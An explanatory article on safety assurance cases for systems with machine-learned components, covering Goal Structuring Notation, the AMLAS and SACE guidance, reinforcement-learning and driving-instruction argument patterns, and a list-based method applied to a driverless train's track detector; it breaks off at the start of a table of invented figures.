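# Safety assurance cases for AI-based autonomous systems

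## What a safety case is and why machine learning makes one hard to write

A safety assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and medical devices, and in many of these industries a regulator must accept the case before the system may operate. A safety case is harder to write when the system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the obstacle detector in a driverless train and the software that looks for tumours in a scan.

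*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), a vocabulary standard, defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact with a "convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence" in a given context. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety. "Sound" has its logical meaning here, which is that the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes the milder 2019 edition, which only required the document to "support the contention" that its claim holds. No author can be certain of meeting the new definition, because premises about how a machine will behave in service are estimates.

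The parts of a safety case are easy to confuse. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition also includes the limits on uncertainty and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "The robot is safe" is too vague to count. "During its first two years in lit aisles, the detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand" is much closer, but it still lacks a figure for how sure the author is. Evidence is the data that the argument refers to, such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that explains why those data support the claim. Context sets the scope, such as which building and which software version. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it.

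None of this guarantees a good case. An earlier edition of the companion part on assurance cases in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* requires a case to have a certain structure and certain contents but sets no requirements for their quality, so a company could meet that standard with a poor argument.

### A safety argument as a diagram

Engineers often draw the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, shows claims as goals and evidence as solutions. Take an invented warehouse robot that must stop for people:

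| Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The robot stops before it touches a person in its path. | Top of the diagram |
| Context C1 | Lit indoor aisles, dry floor, robot speed up to 1.5 metres per second | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over the two steps of a stop: detecting the person, then braking | G1 |
| Assumption A1 | Nobody moves towards the robot faster than 2 metres per second. | S1 |
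| Sub-goal G2 | The detector reports every person by the time they are 4 metres away. | S1 |
| Sub-goal G3 | The loaded robot comes to rest within 1 metre and 1 second of a report. | S1 |
| Evidence Sn1 | Results of 5,000 staged approaches to the detector | G2 |
| Evidence Sn2 | Records of brake tests at full load | G3 |

During the second that the robot needs to stop, it travels at most one metre and the person at most two, so together they cover at most three of the four metres between them. If G2, G3 and A1 are true, G1 follows. The diagram has to include the assumption A1 because, if somebody runs at 4 metres per second, the two can collide before the robot has stopped, even though both sub-goals are still true.

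The brake tests are stronger evidence than the detector tests. The mechanics of braking are well understood, so engineers can infer a good deal about lighter loads from tests at full load. The 5,000 staged approaches show how the detector behaved on those occasions, but engineers need a further argument to conclude that it will detect every person in every aisle.

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets the shapes and rules for GSN diagrams. Goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, solutions are circles, and assumptions are ovals marked with the letter A. A justification gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The diagram may not contain loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that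 an argument is true, but the diagram does make the argument easier to challenge. For example, a reviewer of the robot case might point out that nothing in the diagram covers a worker who steps out from between two shelves two metres ahead of the robot, and who was therefore never visible at four metres.

The other common notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, arranges its three elements in much the same way. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for the UK defence sector, treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques for explaining how evidence supports a top-level claim.

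### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases grew out of the British regulation of hazardous industrial plants. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, nuclear operators had to justify their reactors' safety to a licensing inspectorate. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Railway companies took on a similar duty in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases a requirement in its Defence Standard 00-56.

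A prescriptive standard lists the steps that a developer must carry out to comply. The committee that wrote the standard is responsible for the reasons why those steps should lead to a safe product. In a safety case, the developer must give the reasons and may choose the evidence. This freedom suits a new technology for which nobody has agreed on a list of steps, but it also lets an author start from the conclusion and work backwards, a fault that the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft criticized.

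The two approaches mix in practice. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, note that assurance of complex software often relies on a justification based on standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, prescribes a development process and also calls for a safety case. In some industries, though, prescriptive standards offer little help with learned components. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on how to build or certify it.

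### Hazards, risk and operating conditions

Whatever notation they use, the people writing a safety case need to know what could go wrong. A hazard is a source of harm, such as a robot that keeps moving towards a person. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The formal ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is broader and includes financial loss. Nobody can reduce the risk of a moving machine to zero, so the top claim is usually that the system is "acceptably safe". The level of risk that counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

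The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work, such as places, weather, light and speed. Context C1 above is a very small ODD. The ODD of a regional train on open track includes fog, low sun, level crossings and animals. Thomas and Conrad give three typical safety goals for such a train: it should recognize dangerous objects in the space it needs to pass through, recognize people in or near that space, and avoid emergency braking without cause. The last goal conflicts with the other two, because a detector that triggered braking for every shadow would never miss a person but would make the railway unusable.

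### The semantic gap

Thomas and Conrad's goals are less precise than they sound, because somebody still has to define what a dangerous object looks like. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace the gap to the complexity of the surroundings and of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A city street changes all the time, and pedestrians may behave differently once driverless cars are common. A human driver uses judgement where the rules are incomplete. Without a driver, the specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

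With machine learning, developers can train a network on thousands of examples of pedestrians without ever defining what a pedestrian is. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set covers only the examples in it, and that ISO 26262 assumes a component's safety requirements are completely specified. Burton and colleagues give an example of how a trained network can go wrong. It might put the probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Instead of writing a complete specification, developers have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended.

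Developers can translate an intention into a requirement that testers can check. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), for instance, turns the task of identifying a pedestrian into a rule that every box the model draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Alone, this rule does not cover pedestrians for whom the model draws no box.

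Even a system that does exactly what its specification requires can be dangerous. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of mobile robots in open work yards, among cyclists and many other moving objects, where the specified behaviour might be unsafe in a situation nobody foresaw. This problem also affects the safety case. *Safe AI* (2022) links semantic gaps to badly chosen acceptance criteria and to doubt about whether the statements in a safety case reflect the safety the system actually achieves.

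A manufacturer can narrow the semantic gap by restricting a car to certain stretches of motorway in good weather with no overtaking, but this makes the car less useful. It can also add a special function for each gap it finds, such as a microphone system that recognizes sirens. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), each addition makes the vehicle more complex, new rare situations keep arising, and the semantic gap remains unsolved in general.

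### Traceability, coverage and verification

Conventional software assurance also depends on people being able to read the program. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) compared deep neural networks with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and found that this dependence causes problems with traceability, coverage and verification. Thomas and Conrad found the same problems in driverless trains.

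Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement down to the source code and the tests, and back up again. In a hand-written controller, a requirement to brake for objects within 4 metres can be traced to a few lines of code with the number 4 in them. In a trained network, the behaviour depends on the weights, which are numbers set by a training algorithm, and no engineer can point to the weights that deal with a crouching person. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as a configuration file, for which DO-178C has separate rules. They judge that a developer could not meet those rules for a large network, because the rules require verifying all behaviour that results from the file.

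Engineers check the coverage of their tests by first confirming that every requirement has a test, and then measuring how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test has reached may contain a function that nobody asked for. Measuring code coverage works for conventional programs because different inputs take different paths through the code. A neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so almost any input runs almost all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage.

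In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code in every network tested but never activated more than 34% of the neurons, the small computing units of a network. In three networks that classify photographs, they activated between 0.3% and 1.5%. Neuron coverage is more informative than code coverage, but it too can reach 100% without thorough testing. One complete test set activated every neuron in the networks it tested, but activating each neuron once falls far short of testing the combinations in which neurons act together. Thomas and Conrad find no universally accepted measure of structural coverage for learned components.

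Verification here includes human review to check that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent. If the trained model replaces those requirements, the reviewers have nothing they can read. They can still run the model on test data, which Dmitriev and colleagues accept as support for some of the verification objectives.

How much of an obstacle this is depends on what happens when the software fails. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network with fixed weights can meet every objective at Level D, provided that the developers treat the trained model as a set of low-level requirements. The argument works because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. Companies can therefore use learned components for minor functions under existing rules, but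 the model is no easier to understand, and the argument can't be used for a component on which lives depend.

Schnitzer and colleagues are more pessimistic about testing. They argue that a conservative approach would need an impractically large number of samples, and conclude that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, and testing against requirements are both "rendered impossible". That seems too strong. Thomas and Conrad describe a partial remedy. Engineers divide the ODD into many small pieces, then check that the training data represent each piece and that the component performs well in it. Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to support a basic or initial level of safety integrity, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses without further safeguards in the surrounding system.

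### What evidence is available

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists the usual supports for a safety argument: conformance to standards, a record of safe use, field testing, simulation and formal proof. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where learned components handle perception and decisions. The German research project safe.trAIn is preparing a safety case for a driverless regional train. The project combines a tailored development process, different kinds of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. Independent assessors and regulators provide a further check.

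Each of these kinds of evidence has different gaps. Development records can show that people labelled the images carefully, but not what the network learned from them. A proof covers only the mathematical model and the properties that somebody managed to write down. Tests on recorded or simulated scenes are repeatable and endanger nobody, but they contain only what their makers recorded or thought to include. Operation in public exposes the system to situations that nobody thought of, but by then it is already moving among people.

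## Argument patterns for machine-learned components

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so a safety case has to combine several kinds and explain how each one supports the claims. An argument pattern helps with this by providing a reusable argument structure with blanks, marked by curly brackets, to fill in for a particular system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that reusing arguments saves effort and spreads good practice, but can be dangerous if an argument does not suit the new system. For instance, an engineer who adapted the warehouse robot's argument for an outdoor robot might forget to change the reference to a dry floor. A pattern leaves such details blank, so the engineer has to supply them each time.

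In 2021, researchers at the University of York published six linked patterns for learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS also sets out a six-stage process that a team follows while developing the component. Each stage produces documents, which the team uses to fill in that stage's pattern at the end of the stage. If a late test fails, the team may have to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

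| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment (G1.1). |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Requirements for the model; results of checking that they are valid | The model satisfies the allocated requirements (G2.1). |
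| 3. Data management | Requirements for the model | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them | The data are sufficient (G3.1). |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements for the model; development data and internal test data | Trained model; internal test results; development log | The development of the model is sufficient (G4.1). |
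| 5. Model verification | Requirements for the model; trained model; verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement (G5.1). |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; trained model; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its allocated requirements as part of the system (G6.1). |

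### The top of the argument

Claim G1.1 refers to "allocated" requirements because a learned component rarely keeps anyone safe by itself. In a driverless car, the camera software finds pedestrians, other software plans a path, and the brakes stop the car, so engineers have to decide what each part must contribute. They can give the camera software a less demanding requirement if a radar also detects obstacles or a person checks the output. If they rely on a person, they have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

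Strategy S1.1 splits the support for G1.1 into a development part and a deployment part. The development part, covering stages 2 to 5, is the argument that the team derived valid requirements for the model and that the trained model meets them. The deployment part, covering stage 6, is the argument that the component still meets its requirements when it runs on the real hardware and sensors.

Assumption A1.1 is that the allocated requirements are correct. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system, which is sensible because the people who train a network are seldom the people who analyse a car's hazards. However, if the assumption is false, the car can be unsafe even when the component fully satisfies G1.1. For example, the engineers might require the software to detect pedestrians at 50 metres when the car needs 60 metres to stop from its highest permitted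 speed.

### From pedestrians to bounding boxes

One example in AMLAS is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The allocated requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. At stage 1 the requirement must be independent of any technology, so engineers write it without reference to networks or images. At stage 2, they turn it into something they can measure in a model's output. An object detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each thing it recognizes, so the requirement becomes that a box may be at most 10% too large in any dimension.

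The rule omits much of the original requirement. If a pedestrian fills 40 by 100 pixels, it allows a box of up to 44 by 110. It does not restrict the box's position, so a box of the right size two metres to the pedestrian's left is acceptable. It also sets no minimum size, so a box around one shoe is acceptable. The rule ignores missed pedestrians and leaves out the 50 metres and the crossing.

Further requirements restore some of this. In the AMLAS example, the detector must also place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the actual position and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do this across the expected range of lighting and for any pose.

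These requirements have gaps. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an invented figure), five pixels in the image corresponds to 25 centimetres at a range of 50 metres and 2.5 centimetres at 5 metres, so the requirement is least strict at long range, where the car most needs an early warning. The accuracy figure is a bigger problem. If accuracy means the share of images that the detector gets right, and 93% of the test images show an empty crossing, a detector that never reports anybody scores 0.93. Separate limits on missed people and false alarms would prevent this. AMLAS itself cautions against relying on a single measure, and adds that some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more serious than reading it as 30 mph.

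AMLAS guards against a bad translation by requiring separate evidence for claim G2.3, that the model's requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones. This evidence can come from expert review or from simulating a system that meets the written requirements. A simulation could expose the weakness of the box rule, because a detector that drew perfectly sized boxes in the wrong places would soon cause a collision. But it will do so only if engineers make the simulated detector as bad as the requirements allow, because a system whose detector made only small, typical errors would drive perfectly well.

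The team also has to explain which parts of the allocated requirement it could not express as requirements for the model, such as a limit on response time, which depends on the hardware. Engineers then have to deal with those parts at the system level.

### Data, training and verification

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the crossing example, relevant pictures are taken from about the height of a car's camera, and a complete set covers the hours and weather in which the car will drive. Accuracy includes a rule for where to put the label on a half-hidden pedestrian, and balance concerns how often each situation appears.

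Completeness soon becomes hard to achieve. In its road-sign example, AMLAS combines 43 signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, giving 16,856 combinations. A program can list the combinations that have no image, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team must then explain why each gap does not matter. AMLAS accepts that most practical systems can't reach full coverage, so claim G3.1 is only that the data are "sufficient", which is a matter of judgement.

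The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which other people collect to try to make the model fail. Developers who know which images cause failures can train the model to handle those images while it still fails on similar ones. Verification data should also include combinations that are rare in ordinary driving, such as fog and ice together with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

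Claim G4.1, about model learning, relies on the internal test results and on a log of the reasons for choosing a type of model, its settings and its tools. The log is weak evidence because the recorded reasons may not be good ones. However, safety work at this stage can change how a model behaves. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. Across 2,160 cases, clinicians had made a large change in 3% and the original model recommended one in 35%. Guided by AMLAS, the developers gave the model information about the relative change in dose, added a training penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and retrained it. The retrained model recommended a large change in 8%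 of cases. Because these results only compare recommendations with clinicians' past decisions, we can't tell from them whether patients would have done better.

During verification, the team must do at least one independent check of every requirement, by testing, mathematical proof or both. During deployment, the team tests the complete system in realistic scenarios and monitors the assumptions behind the model. For example, if the developers assumed daylight, a self-driving car has to measure the light and hand control back to a human driver when it gets too dark.

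The team must also predict the model's errors and design the system to tolerate them. In one AMLAS example, a detector is 80% accurate per frame, and the system uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. Errors in real video are not independent. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall is hard to see in all five frames. The team would therefore need results from real sequences before relying on the 94% figure.

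AMLAS gives the team no pattern for supporting some of the hardest claims. One is that the test platform is representative of the platform the component will run on (G5.6). Another is that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the trained network (G5.8).

### From the component to the whole system

AMLAS covers only the learned component. York's researchers wrote companion guidance for the system around it, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022), and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) have issued version 1.1. SACE has eight stages. Its safety requirements come from an analysis of the system in its environment, so it can supply the evidence for assumption A1.1. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE for trains still at the concept stage, when a company has to decide whether a design is worth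 pursuing.

In Habli and colleagues' version, the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then considers the system inside its defined operating context and outside it, as when a car drives into unexpected fog. For each hazardous scenario, engineers derive requirements and limits on operation.

A satellite that looks for wildfires shows how this works. A neural network on board examines the images and alerts a ground station. Habli and colleagues list two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist. Four requirements follow:

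- The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres.
- It must raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start.
- It must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.
- It must produce no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

No neural network could meet the three-hour limit by itself. If the satellite passed over only twice a day, a fire could burn for almost twelve hours before there was a picture to examine, and an argument about the network alone would not account for that delay.

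The BIG Argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) connects SACE and AMLAS, adds an ethical argument above them, and includes a place for general-purpose models. The ethical argument covers benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice. Its central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected, and one of the supporting claims is that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit. For example, a new system could reduce total injuries while moving the danger from drivers to pedestrians, which would be an improvement under a safety argument based only on the total. Habli and colleagues illustrate the parts with examples from different systems, so the whole structure still needs a complete worked case, and they also call for case studies.

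### Learning by trial and error

AMLAS also concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into service. Paterson and colleagues say their later account of the method is mainly about traditional machine learning rather than large language models. Reinforcement learning has no labelled dataset. The software tries actions, receives a reward signal, and gradually learns which sequences of actions bring the most reward. Nobody can easily label a single action as safe, because the same left turn might be harmless or lead to a collision five seconds later.

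*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. AMLAS-RL replaces the three datasets in AMLAS with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which set out how the software will learn and which situations it will face. Developers do not see the verification plan.

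Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The developers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, and penalized it slightly for time in an unsafe zone and heavily for a collision.

| Measure | Limit | Internal test, 1,000 random trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
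|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in the random trials, but it failed two when the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to revise the plans. This result supports the AMLAS rule that someone other than the developers should look for difficult situations.

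Comparing these results with the limits makes them look more conclusive than they are. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. With 250 trials, the margin is about six points, so a rate of 57.6% does not establish a failure either.

Imrie and colleagues had judged that the vehicle's requirements needed no translation, but the test of the unsafe-zone requirement also differed from its wording. The requirement states that the vehicle will not spend longer than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone. The testers instead measured the average over all missions, and an average of 16 could include many missions well above 20.

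Another slip affects the mathematical model built from 5,000 further trials. The definitions use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed formulas reverse them. Taken literally, the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably only a printing error, since the reported results make sense, but it shows why somebody should check formal properties against the plain-language requirements.

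All of these results come from simulation. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### Driving by instruction

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger could tell the car to overtake or reverse. The model might interpret the scene correctly and still follow a dangerous instruction, a hazard that a pedestrian detector does not have. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, argue that existing methods lack patterns for this risk.

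Yu and colleagues propose one pattern for arguing that an autonomous car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection or changing lanes, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Reversing, for example, is harmless in an empty yard but could kill a child behind the car. Conventional hazard analysis considers only what might go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extend it with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

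The patterns were tried on SimLingo, a research driving system, in a driving simulator. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is the simulator, so the argument does not extend to public roads. One reason given for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which concerns a benchmark score and has little to do with safety. Ambiguous and malicious instructions are left for future work, although passengers will certainly give ambiguous ones.

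### Do generic patterns miss the weaknesses of AI?

The missing instruction hazard illustrates a wider objection. A generic pattern has a place for the claim that the data are sufficient, but it does not assume any particular weakness of AI. A team could fill in every blank without considering that its network might give confident answers for images unlike any in its training data. The finished diagram would still look complete because the pattern has no box for overconfidence.

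Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, make a related criticism focused on generative AI. They find that existing patterns do not deal with capabilities that emerge after training, tasks with no agreed right answer, or systems that keep changing. Continual change is particularly awkward for AMLAS because the team must repeat the deployment stage for every update, but a company that builds on a supplier's language model may not know when the supplier has changed it.

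The York researchers can reasonably reply that AMLAS requires a team to look for weaknesses even though it doesn't list them. The team must analyse the model's outputs in detail and feed any new kind of failure back into the system's hazard analysis. It must also predict erroneous inputs and outputs, and justify why its predictions are sufficient. A generic duty like this also continues to apply as systems change. A list of weaknesses drawn up for image classifiers in 2021 might well have left out dangerous instructions from passengers, but the duty to analyse failures covers them. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) is more general still. It is independent of any argument structure, and its users must justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate".

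This reply is only partly convincing. Some of the most specific advice in AMLAS, such as how to avoid overfitting (learning the training data so closely that the model does badly on anything new), appears in notes and examples, which are meant as clarification. Only the "shall" sentences are compulsory, so a team in a hurry could ignore the notes and still say that it had followed AMLAS. The compulsory analysis also depends on what the team thinks of, and an assessor with no list to compare it against will find omissions hard to spot. Schnitzer and colleagues start from such a list and ask for evidence that the developer has dealt with each weakness on it. No list can include undiscovered weaknesses, so a careful team would use one to check, rather than replace, the analysis that AMLAS requires.

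## Schnitzer's method of showing that known AI weaknesses are dealt with

Schnitzer and colleagues call their list-based method the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. An AI safety concern is an underlying issue specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. The method organizes a safety argument by what tends to go wrong with AI, rather than by stage of development as AMLAS does. The researchers, most of whom worked at Siemens, illustrated it with the driverless regional train of the safe.trAIn project, which ended in March 2025.

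### Where the list comes from

The list began at Bosch, the car-parts maker, with *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), which described nine concerns about the neural networks that cars use to perceive their surroundings. Four are about data: the training data may be a poor sample of the real world, the world changes after training, test images may be too similar to training images, and labels may be wrong. Three are about the network itself: nobody can follow how it reaches its answers, its stated confidence is unreliable, and small changes in the input can cause errors. The other two are about testing, which seldom covers rare dangerous situations and usually relies on measures that don't account for safety.

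Willers and colleagues also explain how a concern leads to a failure. If a developer collects all the training images in summer, the network has a weakness, but it causes no error until the car drives in snow. The snow is the triggering event, and the error might be a missed pedestrian. Other concerns never cause an error by themselves. For example, a network that nobody understands may work well, but its weaknesses are harder to find.

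In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) extended the list from cars to AI in general. They borrowed the idea from conventional engineering, where teams often start with a standard list of hazards, such as the one for machines annexed to the EU's machinery directive. Their list also covers problems outside safety, such as discrimination.

Each entry has three labels, which help a company decide when to act, how to act and who should do it. The first gives the stage of the life cycle: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second gives the type of problem. Overfitting is technical, so a program can detect it by comparing results on training data with results on other data. A poor choice of model is procedural, and one remedy is to have developers write down their reasons. Discrimination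 is socio-technical, because people have to agree on what is fair before anyone can measure it. The third label separates problems that AI developers can handle alone from those, such as an inadequate ODD, that also need experts on the application.

The 2023 list was a starting point, built around one industrial use in a power grid, and its compilers said that it mainly covered deep neural networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) expanded earlier lists for cars to fourteen concerns. The safe.trAIn project slightly modified the power-grid list and ended up with 22 entries.

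### Four elements and four steps

The list of concerns is one of the method's four elements. The others are metrics and mitigation measures, which measure or reduce a concern; the life cycle, which determines when to apply them; and verifiable requirements. A verifiable requirement is worded so that the evidence either meets it or does not. Usually it sets a threshold for a metric. For a concern that nobody can measure, such as a poor choice of model, it can instead require a review, for example that at least *n* independent experts approve the written reasons for the design, with a higher *n* for more critical systems.

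A team applies the method in four steps:

1. **Select the concerns.** Experts in AI, safety and railways start from a published list, remove what does not apply and add what is missing. A team that uses no synthetic data can drop the concern about synthetic data.
2. **Break each concern into sub-goals that someone can measure.** For a regional train, robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain. For a vehicle that never leaves a factory building, it generally doesn't.
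3. **Write verifiable requirements for each sub-goal.**
4. **Apply the metrics and measures during the life cycle.** If the results fall short of a requirement, the team corrects the problem and measures again until they meet it.

The team records all this in a table, with one row for each combination of concern, life cycle stage, requirement, measure and system component. An engineer can filter the table to see, for instance, everything due during data collection. The table also shows which concerns have no measure yet.

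The loop in step 4 can inflate the final score. Willers and colleagues warn that developers who keep training a model until it reaches its target have in effect fitted it to the test data. The last measurement therefore needs data not used in the loop, like the verification data in AMLAS.

### The track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the method to the train's track detector. This network takes a camera image and gives each pixel the value 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. The train can use the result to tell whether an obstacle is on the track or beside it. The worked example covers three concerns:

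| Concern | Sub-goal | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines, and the labellers have passed a test on them. |
| Inaccurate labels | Checks on label accuracy and its effect | An inspector has reviewed more than *x*% of the labels, and label errors change performance by no more than a threshold. |
| Inaccurate labels | Automatic detection of errors | The team has corrected or removed every image that the detection program flagged. |
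| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference in score is within a threshold. |
| Synthetic data | Similar perception of real and synthetic images | The difference in the network's internal activity is within a threshold. |
| Lack of robustness | No need for protection against deliberate attacks | Experts have approved an argument for leaving attacks out. |
| Lack of robustness | Robustness in the conditions of the ODD | The score reaches a threshold in each condition. |
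| Lack of robustness | No unknown weaknesses | The score reaches a threshold on images from a search for further weaknesses. |

The scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the model and the label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose that the label marks 10,000 pixels, the model marks 12,000, and 9,000 of these pixels are the same. Together they mark 13,000 different pixels, so the IoU is 9,000 / 13,000, or about 0.69. A perfect match scores 1. The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over a dataset.

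### Inaccurate labels

The detector learns whatever its labels define as track. If one person labels only the metal rails and another labels the whole track bed, the network is trained on contradictory examples. Networks can tolerate many random errors, but systematic errors are more dangerous. If all the labellers stopped marking the track at 200 metres, for example, the detector could learn that tracks end there. The method therefore starts with written guidelines and trained labellers.

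To find out how much label errors matter, the team trains the same type of network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels that it has deliberately made worse. It then tests both models on separate images with accurate labels. The requirement is:

|mIoU(accurate) − mIoU(inaccurate)| ≤ ε₁

Here ε₁ is a threshold the team chose beforehand. A small difference shows that the network tolerates errors of the kind tested, so the artificial errors should resemble those that labellers make. The result comes from two experimental models, not the one on the train, so Schnitzer and colleagues require all three to have the same training set-up, including the network's design and starting weights.

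The requirement for human review is weaker because it sets a minimum number of labels to review but no maximum number of errors. If an inspector reviews 20% of the labels and has to correct half of them, the review would still meet a 20% target, even though about half of the remaining labels are probably wrong too. A limit on the error rate in the sample would fix this.

To detect labelling errors automatically, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, which uses a separate model's predictions to estimate which labels are wrong. The quality of these estimates depends on that model. It may make wrong predictions for an unusual scene even when the label is correct, so removing every flagged image could discard some of the most useful examples.

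### Synthetic data

Developers have few real images of railway accidents, so they may train and test on synthetic ones. This creates a reality gap, the difference between how a model performs on synthetic data and on real data. The first requirement limits the difference in score:

|mIoU(real) − mIoU(synthetic)| ≤ ε₂

The following figures are invented, with ε₂ set at 0.03:

| Images | Share of each dataset | mIoU on real images | mIoU on synthetic images |
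|---|---|---|---|
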